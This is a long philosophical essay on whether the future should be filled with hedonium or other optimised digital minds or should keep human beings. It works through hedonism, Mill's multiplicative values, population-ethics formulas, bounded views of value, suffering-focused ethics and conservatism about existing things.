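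Hedonists usually defend poetry and mathematics by pointing to the pleasures they lead to later. A poet comforts other people, a mathematician helps engineers, and neither suffers afterwards for the pleasure. Smart saw that this defence might not work in a world where people could safely get their pleasure from electrodes. It certainly wouldn't work in a galaxy where machines do all the maintenance and no one can get bored. He also remarked that replacing most people with a larger number of contented sheep could never become a practical question, but hedonium raises much the same question on a far larger scale.

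Smart thought we are reluctant to call the wired-up man happy because the word "happy" partly expresses approval, so using it implies that we would welcome being like him. We might be perfectly contented once somebody had wired us up, and still be dismayed today to learn that it will happen tomorrow. Smart thought that these two attitudes conflict and that no further fact decides between them. The man can at least say that he wouldn't swap his life for ours, but a hedonium reward circuit without language or preferences can't endorse anything, which leaves only the attitude of the people deciding whether to build it.

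The rats' behaviour is weak evidence of what would satisfy a person. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* notes that people who have stimulated their own brains in laboratories have not kept going until they collapsed, at least with present electrodes.

Smart accepted a more uncomfortable consequence of valuing pleasure no matter what it is about. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is delighted by the false belief that others are being tortured. Smart preferred this universe to an empty one because the sadist is happy. By the same reasoning, hedonium that gloats is as good as hedonium that feels love if the pleasure is equally strong.

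### Haydn and the oyster

In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), J. M. E. McTaggart compared a human life full of knowledge, virtue and love with an oyster-like life with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough. Roger Crisp revived the case in 1997 with a story, and *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* quotes it and accepts its conclusion. In the story, an angel offers a soul either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, which ends at 77, or the life of an oyster, which feels like floating very drunk in a warm bath and can last as long as the soul likes. If a year as Haydn contains a million times as much pleasure as a year as the oyster, the oyster's life contains more pleasure in total once it passes 77 million years.

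Hedonium's pleasure is supposed to be intense, unlike the oyster's. But a hedonist who wants the most pleasure per joule might still make minds as simple as an oyster's, since tiny minds may produce pleasure more efficiently than large ones.

Kraut considers four ways to avoid McTaggart's conclusion, but most of them don't undermine the case for hedonium. One is that an oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so its pleasures never add up to a better life. A designer could instead make a billion short-lived oysters, and on the total view their pleasures would still add up to a better world. Two others limit how much good pleasure can do an oyster, whether the oyster eventually reaches that limit or only keeps getting closer to it. The designer could again make new oysters before the old ones got near the limit.

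Kraut prefers the fourth, on which some goods belong to a higher order. Enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, just as no number of C papers makes a student better than one with a few A papers. On this view, no quantity of hedonium would be better than enough of a higher good. A critic can ask where the higher order begins. Suppose Haydn's life repeatedly becomes 1% less rich and twice as long. After about 1,375 steps it is a millionth as rich, roughly like the oyster's. If Haydn's original life is still better than the last one, then at some step no extra length could make up for a 1% loss of richness.

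Kraut replies that no explanation is needed, because we know both kinds of good from experience and can see which is better. That is fairly convincing for the warm bath, which most people can imagine well enough, but less so for hedonium, because nobody has felt the most intense pleasure that physics allows.

A hedonist can also side with Haydn by following John Stuart Mill, who held that some pleasures are more valuable than others. Crisp (2017) traces the idea back to Plato's *Republic*, where intellectual pleasures rank above bodily ones. A hedonist who agreed with Mill would want a galaxy of minds that enjoy understanding things. Such minds would need something to understand and the ability to understand it, so they would be much less like hedonium.

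### The same moment a trillion times

The forum essay that distinguishes pleasure from happy lives gives the example of a man about to propose to his girlfriend. A designer simulates his state of mind, then his perception of her saying yes, and runs the two on a loop. This takes far less computing than simulating the whole relationship each time. The man never gets bored, because he never remembers asking before. If only pleasure matters, a galaxy filled with these loops could easily be better than one filled with marriages.

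The essay compares pleasure to GDP, which usually rises with people's welfare. If GDP stopped rising with welfare, we would stop pursuing it, so GDP was never what mattered. Likewise, anyone who would reject the loops already thinks that something other than pleasure matters. This holds even if the loops are impossible because consciousness requires something like a whole life.

The post that proposes hedonium as the goal for advanced AI argues that people come to treat variety as good in itself because it usually makes life more pleasant. Similarly, someone who has only ever seen one-dollar bills might judge money by the size of the pile, and be slow to see that a small pile of hundreds is worth more. The post compares ten seconds at a beach with five seconds there and five at a waterfall, all equally pleasant. Anyone who prefers the second option is probably imagining that the change of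 scene adds pleasure, and so counting the same pleasure twice. By this reasoning, the post argues that on reflection we would prefer a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss to an ordinary middle-class life.

The warning about counting twice is fair, but the conclusion depends on an ambiguity in how the post measures happiness. It rates each moment by how much a person would like to relive it, but someone might rather relive a last conversation with a dying parent than a more enjoyable afternoon. A ranking of single moments also doesn't tell us how to combine them, since a woman who would gladly relive her wedding day once might not want 30,000 wedding days instead of a life.

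A designer could remove boredom, but that wouldn't settle whether a repeated activity was worth doing. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers this kind of question for people who have no practical problems left. Once machines can do everything better, human effort no longer achieves anything that wouldn't have happened anyway. Bostrom thinks social life could still give people purposes, and he asks whether they would eventually run out of interesting things to do if lives were very long or populations enormous.

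Neither worry is a reason to prefer human bodies. A human carpenter is as redundant as a digital one if a robot makes better chairs. And if value depends on how different lives are from one another, filling a galaxy with people who have nearly the same brain would be a poor way to get it, because designers could make many more kinds of mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if diversity matters, a future of identical lives could lose almost all its value, even if each life were the best possible. That is a reason to include some humans, but not to give them most of the space.

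### When one missing ingredient ruins the whole

Someone can reject hedonism and still conclude that we should fill the galaxy with hedonium. Suppose that pleasure, friendship and knowledge are all good, and that each adds to the value of the future separately and without limit. The best plan is then to use all available energy for whichever good yields the most value per joule. If that good is pleasure, the plan leaves no energy for friendship or knowledge.

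To avoid this, the goods have to depend on one another. Smart suggests a rough way to express Mill's view, in which the value of an experience is a product,

*x* × *y* × *z*,

where *x* is how pleasant it is and the other letters stand for other qualities. If any of them is zero, so is the product. Let *y* be friendship and *z* knowledge, and hedonium is worth nothing, however large *x* becomes.

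A designer who accepts this formula and has a fixed amount of energy should divide it equally. If each good grows in proportion to the energy spent on it, equal thirds give a product of

⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.037,

while spending 90% on pleasure and 5% on each of the others gives 0.002. The equal split remains best even if pleasure is a thousand times cheaper to produce than friendship, because cheap pleasure multiplies both totals by the same amount.

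Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of a whole future may come from multiplying several factors together. If ten factors each reach 90% of their best level, the future gets only 35% of its possible value, and if any factor is at zero, it gets nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, similarly argued in 2009 that leaving out a single human value could ruin the result. For example, a machine that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

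This doesn't refute hedonism, because a hedonist denies that friendship and novelty are ingredients at all, but it makes hedonium a risky choice for anyone who is unsure. Even if hedonists are right, a galaxy of happy minds with friends and projects still contains a great deal of pleasure, though less than it could, whereas a galaxy of hedonium is worthless if Mill's formula is right.

### Does any good need a human body?

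The main alternatives to hedonism therefore support making richer minds. They would also support making human bodies if the extra goods required them. Nozick's three reasons for refusing the experience machine don't show that they do, because his machine isolates and deceives its user, and digital minds need not live like that. In a shared virtual world, they could make real friends and write novels that others read. Their choices would affect other people and shape their own characters. With telescopes and robots, they could study the physical universe as well as we do. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points out that users of Second Life, an online virtual world, already find meaning there.

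Kraut finds that most of the body contributes little to several pleasures that seem physical. Someone who enjoys chocolate cake wants the taste, and would lose nothing of value by tasting it without teeth or a stomach. Bach's violin sonatas can be just as beautiful when no violin is playing. Reading uses so little of the body apart from the brain that the rest hardly matters.

Friendship needs more than one mind, which has a cost. The forum essay with the marriage proposal notes that a hundred solitary minds, each with its own island, might take much less computing than a hundred who all know one another. The second group has

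100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950

relationships to keep track of. But nobody needs to know everyone. If each mind has fifty friends, the cost per mind stays the same however large the population grows.

On preference theories, whether a mind has well-being depends partly on what counts as wanting. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) draws on a distinction between being disposed to pursue something and finding it appealing. If only the second counts, a designer can't create well-being just by programming a machine to seek red buttons. The machine would have to feel the attraction, which may require consciousness but doesn't obviously require a body. Many people alive today want to keep their bodies, and nothing else would satisfy that desire, but a new mind needn't have it.

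Physical achievement is a harder case. A digital climber could train for years and still fail on a virtual mountain as steep as Everest, or could climb the real one in a robot, but neither would be the feat of getting a human body to the top. Pregnancy and the touch of one living body on another also require bodies by definition. If these are goods in their own right, digital lives lack them, but people who never climb or give birth can still have excellent lives. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, a human year takes as much energy as 120 digital years. To justify that energy use, these goods would have to make one year in a body better than 120 digital years of friendship, art and discovery.

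Someone could add having a body as a factor in Mill's product, so that a life without one is worth nothing. But then a woman who lived on without a body after her brain was scanned, and who still had her memories, work and friends, would have a worthless life even if she loved it. It's much easier to believe that her life is missing something valuable than that it is worthless. People may also want to keep human bodies simply because they are human, but that is different from thinking that a good life requires one.

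Minds with friends, memories and projects would use more energy, though. If such a mind uses ten times as much energy as the digital minds in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, its energy advantage over a human body falls from a factor of 120 to 12. If computers only match the brain's efficiency, a mind that needs five times as much energy as a human brain has no advantage.

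## Does adding more happy beings always make the future better?

Nearly all the well-being in a galaxy of optimised minds would belong to beings who will exist only if somebody creates them. On the total view, creating them improves the future as long as their lives are good. But population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, also includes views on which creating them improves the future less, or not at all.

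### One budget, three kinds of mind

Suppose a civilisation can use 100 units of resources to create new minds. A small mind takes 1 unit and has a lifetime welfare of 2, while a large mind takes 10 units and has a lifetime welfare of 15. The civilisation could therefore create 100 small minds or 10 large ones. It could instead create one person in a human body, who would take all 100 units and have a lifetime welfare of 10.

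*Population Ethics* gives a formula for each main view, where *N* is the number of beings and *Q* is their average welfare. On the total view, the value of a population is *N* × *Q*. On a critical-level view it is

*N* × (*Q* − α),

so a life adds value only if its welfare is above the critical level, α. On the average view only *Q* matters. On a variable-value view, *Q* is multiplied by a function of *N* that flattens out as the population grows, so each extra being adds less than the one before. The table uses a critical level of 1 and the function 100*N* ÷ (*N* + 100), which never reaches 100.

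| View | 100 small minds | 10 large minds | One person in a human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 150 | 10 |
| Critical level | 100 | 140 | 9 |
| Variable value | 100 | 136 | 9.9 |
| Average | 2 | 15 | 10 |

Small minds score higher on the total view, but large minds do on the other three. The critical level was set at 1, but large minds would score higher at any level above about 0.56. The variable-value result is less robust, because small minds would score higher, by 182 to 149, if the function levelled off at 1,000 instead of 100.

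None of these views puts the person in a human body first. A critical-level view favours lives with high welfare, whatever they run on, so it would favour humans only if their lives went much better than those of optimised minds. The average view can even count against having any humans. Adding the person to the ten large minds would make the future worse by lowering the average from 15 to about 14.5, even though the person enjoys life and harms nobody. Variable-value views give the same result once the population is large enough.

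On person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody, and most of their supporters think a happy being isn't better off than if it had never existed. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed this up as "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Adding a new mind of either kind therefore doesn't improve the world. If the person in the human body already exists and needs the 100 units to survive, that person should get them.

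A person-affecting view gives a reason to protect people who are alive now. But someone who is neutral about making happy digital minds should be equally neutral about having human children, so the view gives no reason to make sure that anyone has a human body in a thousand years.

### What each view has to accept

The best-known objection to the total view is that it leads to Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which says that for any world of excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living, as long as enough people live in it. In the example, minds that each used a thousandth of a unit and had a welfare of 0.003 would beat both designs, since the budget would support 100,000 of them, with a total welfare of 300. The textbook notes that the total view doesn't necessarily favour huge populations in practice. That is a fair defence for humans, but if tiny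 minds turn out to be the most efficient, a civilisation that followed the total view would deliberately create a world of lives barely worth living.

Defenders of the total view reply that people are bad at imagining very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still worth living. They also have an argument that doesn't assume the total view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out. If 1,000 minds each have a welfare of 10, adding another 1,000 at 6 without affecting the first group doesn't seem to make things worse. Replacing this combined population with 2,000 minds at 8.5 seems better, because both average welfare and equality rise. So 2,000 minds at 8.5 are better than 1,000 at 10, and repeating the two steps leads to an enormous population with a welfare of almost zero.

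The alternatives also have unwelcome results. With a critical level of 1, adding 100 minds with a welfare of 0.5 lowers the value of the world by 50, while adding one tormented mind with a welfare of −40 lowers it by only 41. On this view, it is therefore better to add the tormented mind than the mildly pleasant lives. A critical range avoids this result because adding lives within the range, say between 0 and 3, neither improves nor worsens the world. Large minds would then be worth making, and small ones would not clearly be. But a world of excellent lives would be incomparable with Parfit's world, rather than better than it.

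The simplest person-affecting view counts miserable new lives as bad and happy ones as neutral. On this view, an empty universe would be better than one full of excellent lives in which a few people had a terrible disease. The view also conflicts with a survey MacAskill reported, in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* quotes his summary but argues that giving unhappy lives much more weight than happy ones also has popular support.

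As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, philosophers have proved that several sets of principles are inconsistent, even though each principle looks compelling. Choosing a theory therefore seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up. So the repugnant conclusion is a reason to doubt the total view, but not enough to reject it.

### Why a wonderful future might be worth almost nothing by comparison

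In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure how much better one future is than another, which a ranking alone doesn't show. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future has value *p* if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a eutopia.

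Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in our solar system at any one time. All of them are free and wonderfully happy, and there is very little suffering. Few people would swap this for a 60% chance of something even better and a 40% chance of extinction. By the definition, anyone who refuses the swap values the common-sense utopia at more than 0.6.

On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, because the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. This assumes that nobody else put the other galaxies to very good use. A planner with a linear view would value a guarantee of that society the same as a one-in-20-billion chance of the best feasible future. The common-sense utopia would be worth even less, since it uses one star out of about 10²².

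Moorhouse and MacAskill think value per unit of resources is probably heavy-tailed, meaning a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. If so, a civilisation could fill the whole affectable universe with happy, free beings and still miss most of the achievable value by choosing the wrong kind of being. Beings with human bodies would be the wrong kind at Shulman and Bostrom's ratio of 120 digital years to one human year.

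### How heavy is the tail?

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are heavy-tailed. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The novelist Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he would have made the trade.

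The comparison with wealth and citations is weak, because those accumulate partly through competition, and experiences don't have to compete with each other. The reports of intense experiences are more relevant than they look, because a brain uses roughly the same power whether its owner is ecstatic or bored. Large differences in how good experiences are would therefore also be large differences in value per joule. But people can't measure how many times better one experience is than another, and they may exaggerate.

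The value a civilisation would lose also depends on what it chooses to build. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. People could still design happy minds for selfish reasons, such as wanting to become one. If they chose Pearce's gradients over uniform bliss and used equally efficient hardware, they would lose only about 15% of the maximum value per joule.

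Moorhouse and MacAskill add that being unsure about the tail is enough to make the expected distribution heavy-tailed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use of resources is twice as good as an ordinary one, and a 10% chance that it is a million times as good. On average it is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 ≈ 100,000

times as good. But an ordinary use achieves half of the best value in the first case and a millionth in the second, so on average it achieves 45% of the best. The two averages give such different impressions because the first takes an ordinary use as its unit and the second takes the best use. If the doubt is about how intense bliss can get, an ordinary experience is a natural unit. If it is about whether extreme bliss matters so much, neither unit is clearly right.

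### Does the definition tilt the result?

Measuring value by gambles can mislead, because a person's refusal to gamble might not show how good they think the safe option is. Someone might refuse to risk extinction because they think nobody has the right to stake everyone else's lives, rather than because they think the common-sense utopia is close to ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill separate how good outcomes are from what people may do, but anyone answering their question has to do the same, which is difficult.

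The definition also excludes some views. It requires that any two futures can be compared, and that every future between extinction and the best is as good as some gamble between those two. Views with critical ranges don't meet the first requirement. Kraut's view, that no amount of a lower good outweighs enough of a higher one, may not meet the second. The conclusion that eutopia is hard to reach therefore applies only to views that put all futures on a single scale.

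A low score can also be misleading. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value might sound barren but could be far better than the world today. Its friendships and discoveries would be just as real even though a better future was possible.

### Views with a ceiling

On bounded views, value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single solar system could get close to that limit only on a narrow kind of bounded view. Their reasoning depends on what the limit applies to.

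Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and it may contain vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity would then contribute only a tiny part of the total value, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Using 20 billion galaxies instead of one would therefore still add almost exactly 20 billion times as much value. This argument is convincing only if the other civilisations exist. If we are alone, our future could bring the value of the universe most of the way to its limit.

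Now suppose the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and that it is low enough for a common-sense utopia to get at least halfway there. It then matters how the view combines good and bad things. Take a curve on which *x* units of good are worth *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), and the same amount of bad is worth the negative of that. A future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad is worth

10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41

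if the view applies the curve to good and bad separately. If it subtracts the bad from the good first, the same future has 9 units left and is worth 0.9. A future with 5 units of good and no bad is worth 0.83 either way, so it beats the mixed future on the first method and loses on the second.

The separate method is very demanding. If one star system's worth of good gets halfway to the upper limit, one star system's worth of bad gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that used all 10²² stars in the affectable universe, but devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, would therefore score below 0.5. The same share of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent.

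A view like this weakens the case for keeping human bodies. Ordinary human lives contain pain and grief, and if each painful moment counts separately, even a small human population might use up the whole allowance. Minds that couldn't suffer would avoid that risk. The case for human bodies would be much stronger if the view applied to whole lives instead, because a happy life with some pain in it would then count as a good.

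Among views that limit how much value a future can have, only those with a low limit that applies to humanity's own contribution, after subtracting bad from good, make a mostly great future easy to reach. On such a view, a civilisation of human bodies could come close to the best possible value, even with far less efficient minds. But the view has an odd implication. A future with a million galaxies of suffering and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out would be no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. Views that assess the difference humanity makes can also favour one option over another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value.

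Someone who is unsure which view is right might average the values the views give to a future. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones, for an average of 0.53. This method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought, anyone averaging this way would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in familiar decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd and think more is at stake on unbounded views. In a footnote, they give an argument for the opposite result. Before learning which universe they live in, people with unbounded views would want the most influence in universes where they could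 create even more value than in ours, so perhaps they should have little influence here.

### Staking everything on a tiny chance

Linear views also face the charge of fanaticism, which means preferring a minuscule chance of something enormous to a guarantee of something excellent. Compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Even if the utopia used its one star perfectly, the gamble would be about

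0.00001 × 10²² = 10¹⁷

times as good on a linear view. The seven-neuron networks with a one-in-a-million chance of feeling anything beat human bodies for the same reason.

One reply is that a linear view only ranks outcomes and gambles, so someone can accept it and still refuse on moral grounds to take fanatical gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, but think something is wrong with even calling such a gamble better. Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities, but that breaks the standard rules of expected-value reasoning and requires a cut-off.

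A defender of linear views can also argue that fanaticism follows from a series of reasonable choices. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that MacAskill wrote as part of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, describes the argument. Someone who is certain to get a very good outcome is offered a trade: a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare, and a 0.1% chance of nothing. The trade seems better, and so does another on the same terms. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 × 10⁻²², but the possible welfare is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large. Anyone who thinks the trading should stop before then has to say which trade was the first bad one.

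If value has an upper limit, nobody should risk much for ten times more welfare once the world is near that limit. A gamble with a chance *p* of success can't beat a guaranteed outcome if *p* is smaller than that outcome's share of the maximum value. But a limit seems arbitrary unless there is some reason for it.

### A ceiling that comes from variety

Forethought suggests that the reason could be variety, and starts with a proof that most views of population ethics favour identical copies. Suppose a world contains many different excellent lives, and we raise everyone's welfare to the level of the happiest person. The world improves, since some people are better off and no one is worse off. Now suppose we replace everyone with copies of the happiest person. The number of lives and their welfare levels stay the same, so if only those matter, the new world is just as good. The world of copies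 is therefore better than the original, varied world.

To avoid this, the Saturation View bases a world's value on how fully its good experiences cover the range of possible experiences. Each good experience adds value at its own point in that range and at nearby points, but it adds less when similar experiences already exist. In a simplified version with nine regions, each worth at most 1, endless copies of one kind of mind can't take the total above 6, while a varied population can get close to 9.

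On this view, a galaxy of identical hedonium would be a waste, and so would a galaxy of humans. Human experiences are probably only a small part of the range of possible experiences, and a modest human population could cover that part.

Commenters raised serious objections to MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026). One of them, Paolo Lammens, repeated the charge that people who prefer variety count its effect on welfare twice. Double counting explains some of the intuition that variety matters, but not why a person might regret that an entire kind of joy will never exist.

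Tobias Häberli objected that, on this view, a deep and happy new life adds almost nothing if enough distant aliens have had similar experiences. Worse, if the view applies to suffering too, one more case of torture hardly matters once there has been enough similar torture, although the victim suffers just as much. Forethought calls this "cheap suffering" and considers negative value the strongest objection to the view. Letting suffering add up without limit would solve that problem but bring back fanaticism, because even a tiny chance of a large enough hell would then outweigh an almost certain paradise.

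### Does pain cost the same as pleasure?

The energy that could power hedonium could also power its opposite, dolorium. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman guessed that a joule would produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium. If so, someone who gives pleasure and pain equal weight would consider the future good on balance as long as it contained moderately more hedonium than dolorium. Shulman thought even weak benevolence could achieve that, as could a few hedonists turning themselves into hedonium.

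The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had pointed out in the comments that severe pain is easy to induce, supported this with an argument from physics. A body can be dying in far more ways than it can be healthy, so if pain goes with disordered states and pleasure with ordered ones, pleasure must take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman again answered that the link between pain and damage comes from evolution, and that a designer could leave it out.

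Gwern then argued that a mind with goals for the outside world, and accurate information about it, can be satisfied only if the world really is in good order, which takes energy. That seems correct, but hedonium has no perception and no such goals. The argument implies that minds that care about the real world take more energy to satisfy, but it does little to show that simple pleasure takes more energy than simple pain.

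Knutsson (2017) raised the more basic problem that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain. To compare the energy efficiency of fear and pride, we would need to know how much pride equals a given amount of fear. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a person can notice. But a machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might not feel anything we would recognise as great joy or agony.

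Shulman suggested using the choices that people and animals make between pleasures and pains, which could define a unit for comparing the two. But those choices come from evolved creatures, and Shulman himself thinks evolution may have skewed them. Knutsson's objection therefore leaves the claim that pleasure and pain have equal yields without much support. It doesn't show that pain takes fewer resources to produce, and it weakens the basic case for hedonium less, because that case only requires comparing one pleasure with another.

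Knutsson also notes that pleasure and pain could have equal yields but differ in intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce huge amounts of mild pleasure, while the worst possible pain remained far more intense than any pleasure. The comparison leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which could be lower for pain.

### When suffering counts for more

Equal yields would make mistakes very costly. A bare reward circuit can't report what it feels, so a designer who confused pleasure with pain might fill galaxies with dolorium and never find out. If a project has a chance *p* of going wrong in this way, and a unit of pain counts *w* times as much as a unit of pleasure, the project is worth starting only if

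*p* < 1 ÷ (1 + *w*).

If suffering and happiness have equal weight, any risk below 50% is acceptable. A footnote in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness, after allowing for moral uncertainty. The project could then go ahead with a risk of up to 20% at a weight of four, or about 9% at a weight of ten. At a weight of 1,000, the limit would be about 0.1%.

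Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, and on the strictest ones, no amount of pleasure can make up for severe pain. Magnus Vinding defends such a view in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He argues that a person in agony has an urgent need, while an empty galaxy contains nobody who is missing out on bliss. If pleasure could outweigh pain, it would in principle be right to torture some beings for the enjoyment of others. And when someone in agony judges that nothing could compensate for it, counting pleasure elsewhere as compensation overrides the judgement of the only person who feels that agony.

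Shulman would reply that people have never felt anything like hedonium, so they underestimate what pleasure could be worth. Vinding answers that they haven't felt the worst possible suffering either. He also suggests that evolution gave us a bias in favour of existence that might make us too willing to think happiness justifies suffering. Each side can explain away the other's intuitions, but neither explanation shows who is right. Vinding's point about empty galaxies is stronger, but it has the same drawback as the simplest person-affecting view. If happy lives count for nothing, a barren universe is better than a paradise in which one person has a single day of agony.

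Some suffering-focused philosophers go further and argue that pleasure is only the absence of disturbance, an idea they trace to Epicurus. On this view, a perfectly calm mind is as well off as any mind could be, and even the most intense hedonium would be no improvement.

Someone with a strict suffering-focused view would therefore reject hedonium if there were any risk of pain. Without that risk they could accept it, but would have no reason to want it for its own sake. The pain could result from other people's behaviour as well as from engineering mistakes. Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, pointed out that if a faction were known to care about hedonium, its rivals would have a reason to threaten to make dolorium. Another commenter asked whether rivals might promise extra pleasure instead, but on a strict view that pleasure could not make up for the suffering if someone carried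 out a threat.

A strict suffering-focused view also counts against a future of human bodies, at least as they are now, because every generation of people like us would bring new pain. On this view, a future of minds that were reliably unable to suffer would be better, and an uninhabited universe would be just as good as that.

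## What reasons are there to keep human beings and what people value now?

Comparing whole futures, as population ethics does, leaves out people's duties and attachments. Someone may agree that a galaxy of optimised minds would contain more good than a galaxy of humans and still refuse to kill anyone to make room for those minds. The same person may want humanity to last simply because it is their own kind.

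### Killing people and not creating them

For a strict maximiser, killing a woman to free her resources for better minds differs little from not having a daughter and giving those minds the resources instead. Most people see an enormous difference, because the woman has a life and plans and killing her wrongs her, whereas not conceiving a daughter wrongs nobody. Many people think about property in a similar way. Shulman and Bostrom point out that duty-based theories often regard giving away one's own possessions as generous but optional, and giving away other people's as forbidden. On such theories, a digital mind doesn't acquire a claim to someone's food, or to the matter in their body, just because it could use it better.

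Rights of this kind protect individual people but not the species. If every couple had one child, the population would fall from eight billion to one in about 33 generations, or a thousand years, and this could happen without anyone harming anyone. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) proposes that humanity end in roughly this way, without force or suicide, either by making each generation much smaller than the last or by having artificial children instead of biological ones.

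A right to have children would make the end of humanity less likely. As long as some people want human children, others can end the species only by stopping them, and Shiller accepts that reproductive autonomy may give everyone the final say over their own family. Humanity could then last for as long as enough people wanted it to. But such a right doesn't explain why anyone should want humanity to last, and it doesn't support filling distant galaxies with people who don't yet exist.

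### Keeping a good thing when a better one is on offer

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He thought that someone who happily destroys a fine statue, because that is the only way to make a slightly better one, treats the statue as a mere container for beauty. He also thought people have reason to keep things they have a special connection to, and should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

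The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, expresses them as a condition. A new thing worth *y* should replace an existing thing worth *x* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight the existing thing gets because it exists. If a human community is worth 100 and the extra weight is 20, the replacement has to be worth more than 120. At Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120 digital years to one human year, the replacement would be worth 12,000. To block it, the bias would have to be at least 119 times the community's own value. Cohen's argument is therefore a good reason not to exchange humanity for something slightly better, but advocates of optimised minds promise something far better. Nor does it support settling humans around stars where nobody lives, since there are no people there to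 conserve.

Bader also shows that the bias can protect a mistake. Suppose the extra weight is always 20, second-rate digital minds are worth 115 and excellent ones 130. The excellent minds should replace the community, but the second-rate ones shouldn't. If somebody installs the second-rate minds anyway, they become the existing thing and count as 135, so the excellent minds shouldn't replace them. Bader concludes that extra value is the wrong explanation for why existing things aren't replaceable, and that it would be better to say they have a status we ought to respect.

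Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, develops the idea that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that we have reason to preserve them when this is good for them. If a woman dies at 40, she loses decades that would have been good for her, and no replacement can give them back to her. A pleasant sensation is good only for whoever feels it, so nobody has reason to keep one when a slightly better one is available, although Cohen's principle seems to imply that they do. This is a convincing account of what is wrong with turning people into hedonium, which treats them as if they were sensations.

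On Nebel's view, though, we have no such reason to create new people, because someone who never exists isn't worse off for it. The view supports keeping the species going only if humanity as a whole can fare well or badly. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems, friendships and works of art can fare well or badly, so including a species would not be a large step. But many philosophers would say that only living or sentient beings can.

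The reasons may also come from our own attachments. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people grow attached to whatever makes up their lives, and that breaking an attachment is painful. A man who was always ready to swap his wife for a slightly better match would never be content, so some loyalty to what we already have is justified. Attachment explains why people want to restore a lost building or custom, and why the wish fades as they get used to its replacement. The reason to keep humanity could fade in the same way. If people gradually came to prefer the company of digital minds, their descendants might let the species die out without feeling much loss.

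Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can still give history some weight. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that they can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. No newly designed species could have humanity's history, but a small surviving population would carry it on as well as a vast one would.

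### Loyalty to one's own species

Peter Singer popularised the term speciesism. According to *Science and Speciesism*, he defined it as a bias in favour of one's own species and against the interests of others. The objection to this bias is that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a digital mind would lose as much by being switched off as a human would by starving, feeding the human instead of running the digital mind, just because she is human, looks like favouring someone because they are of one's own race.

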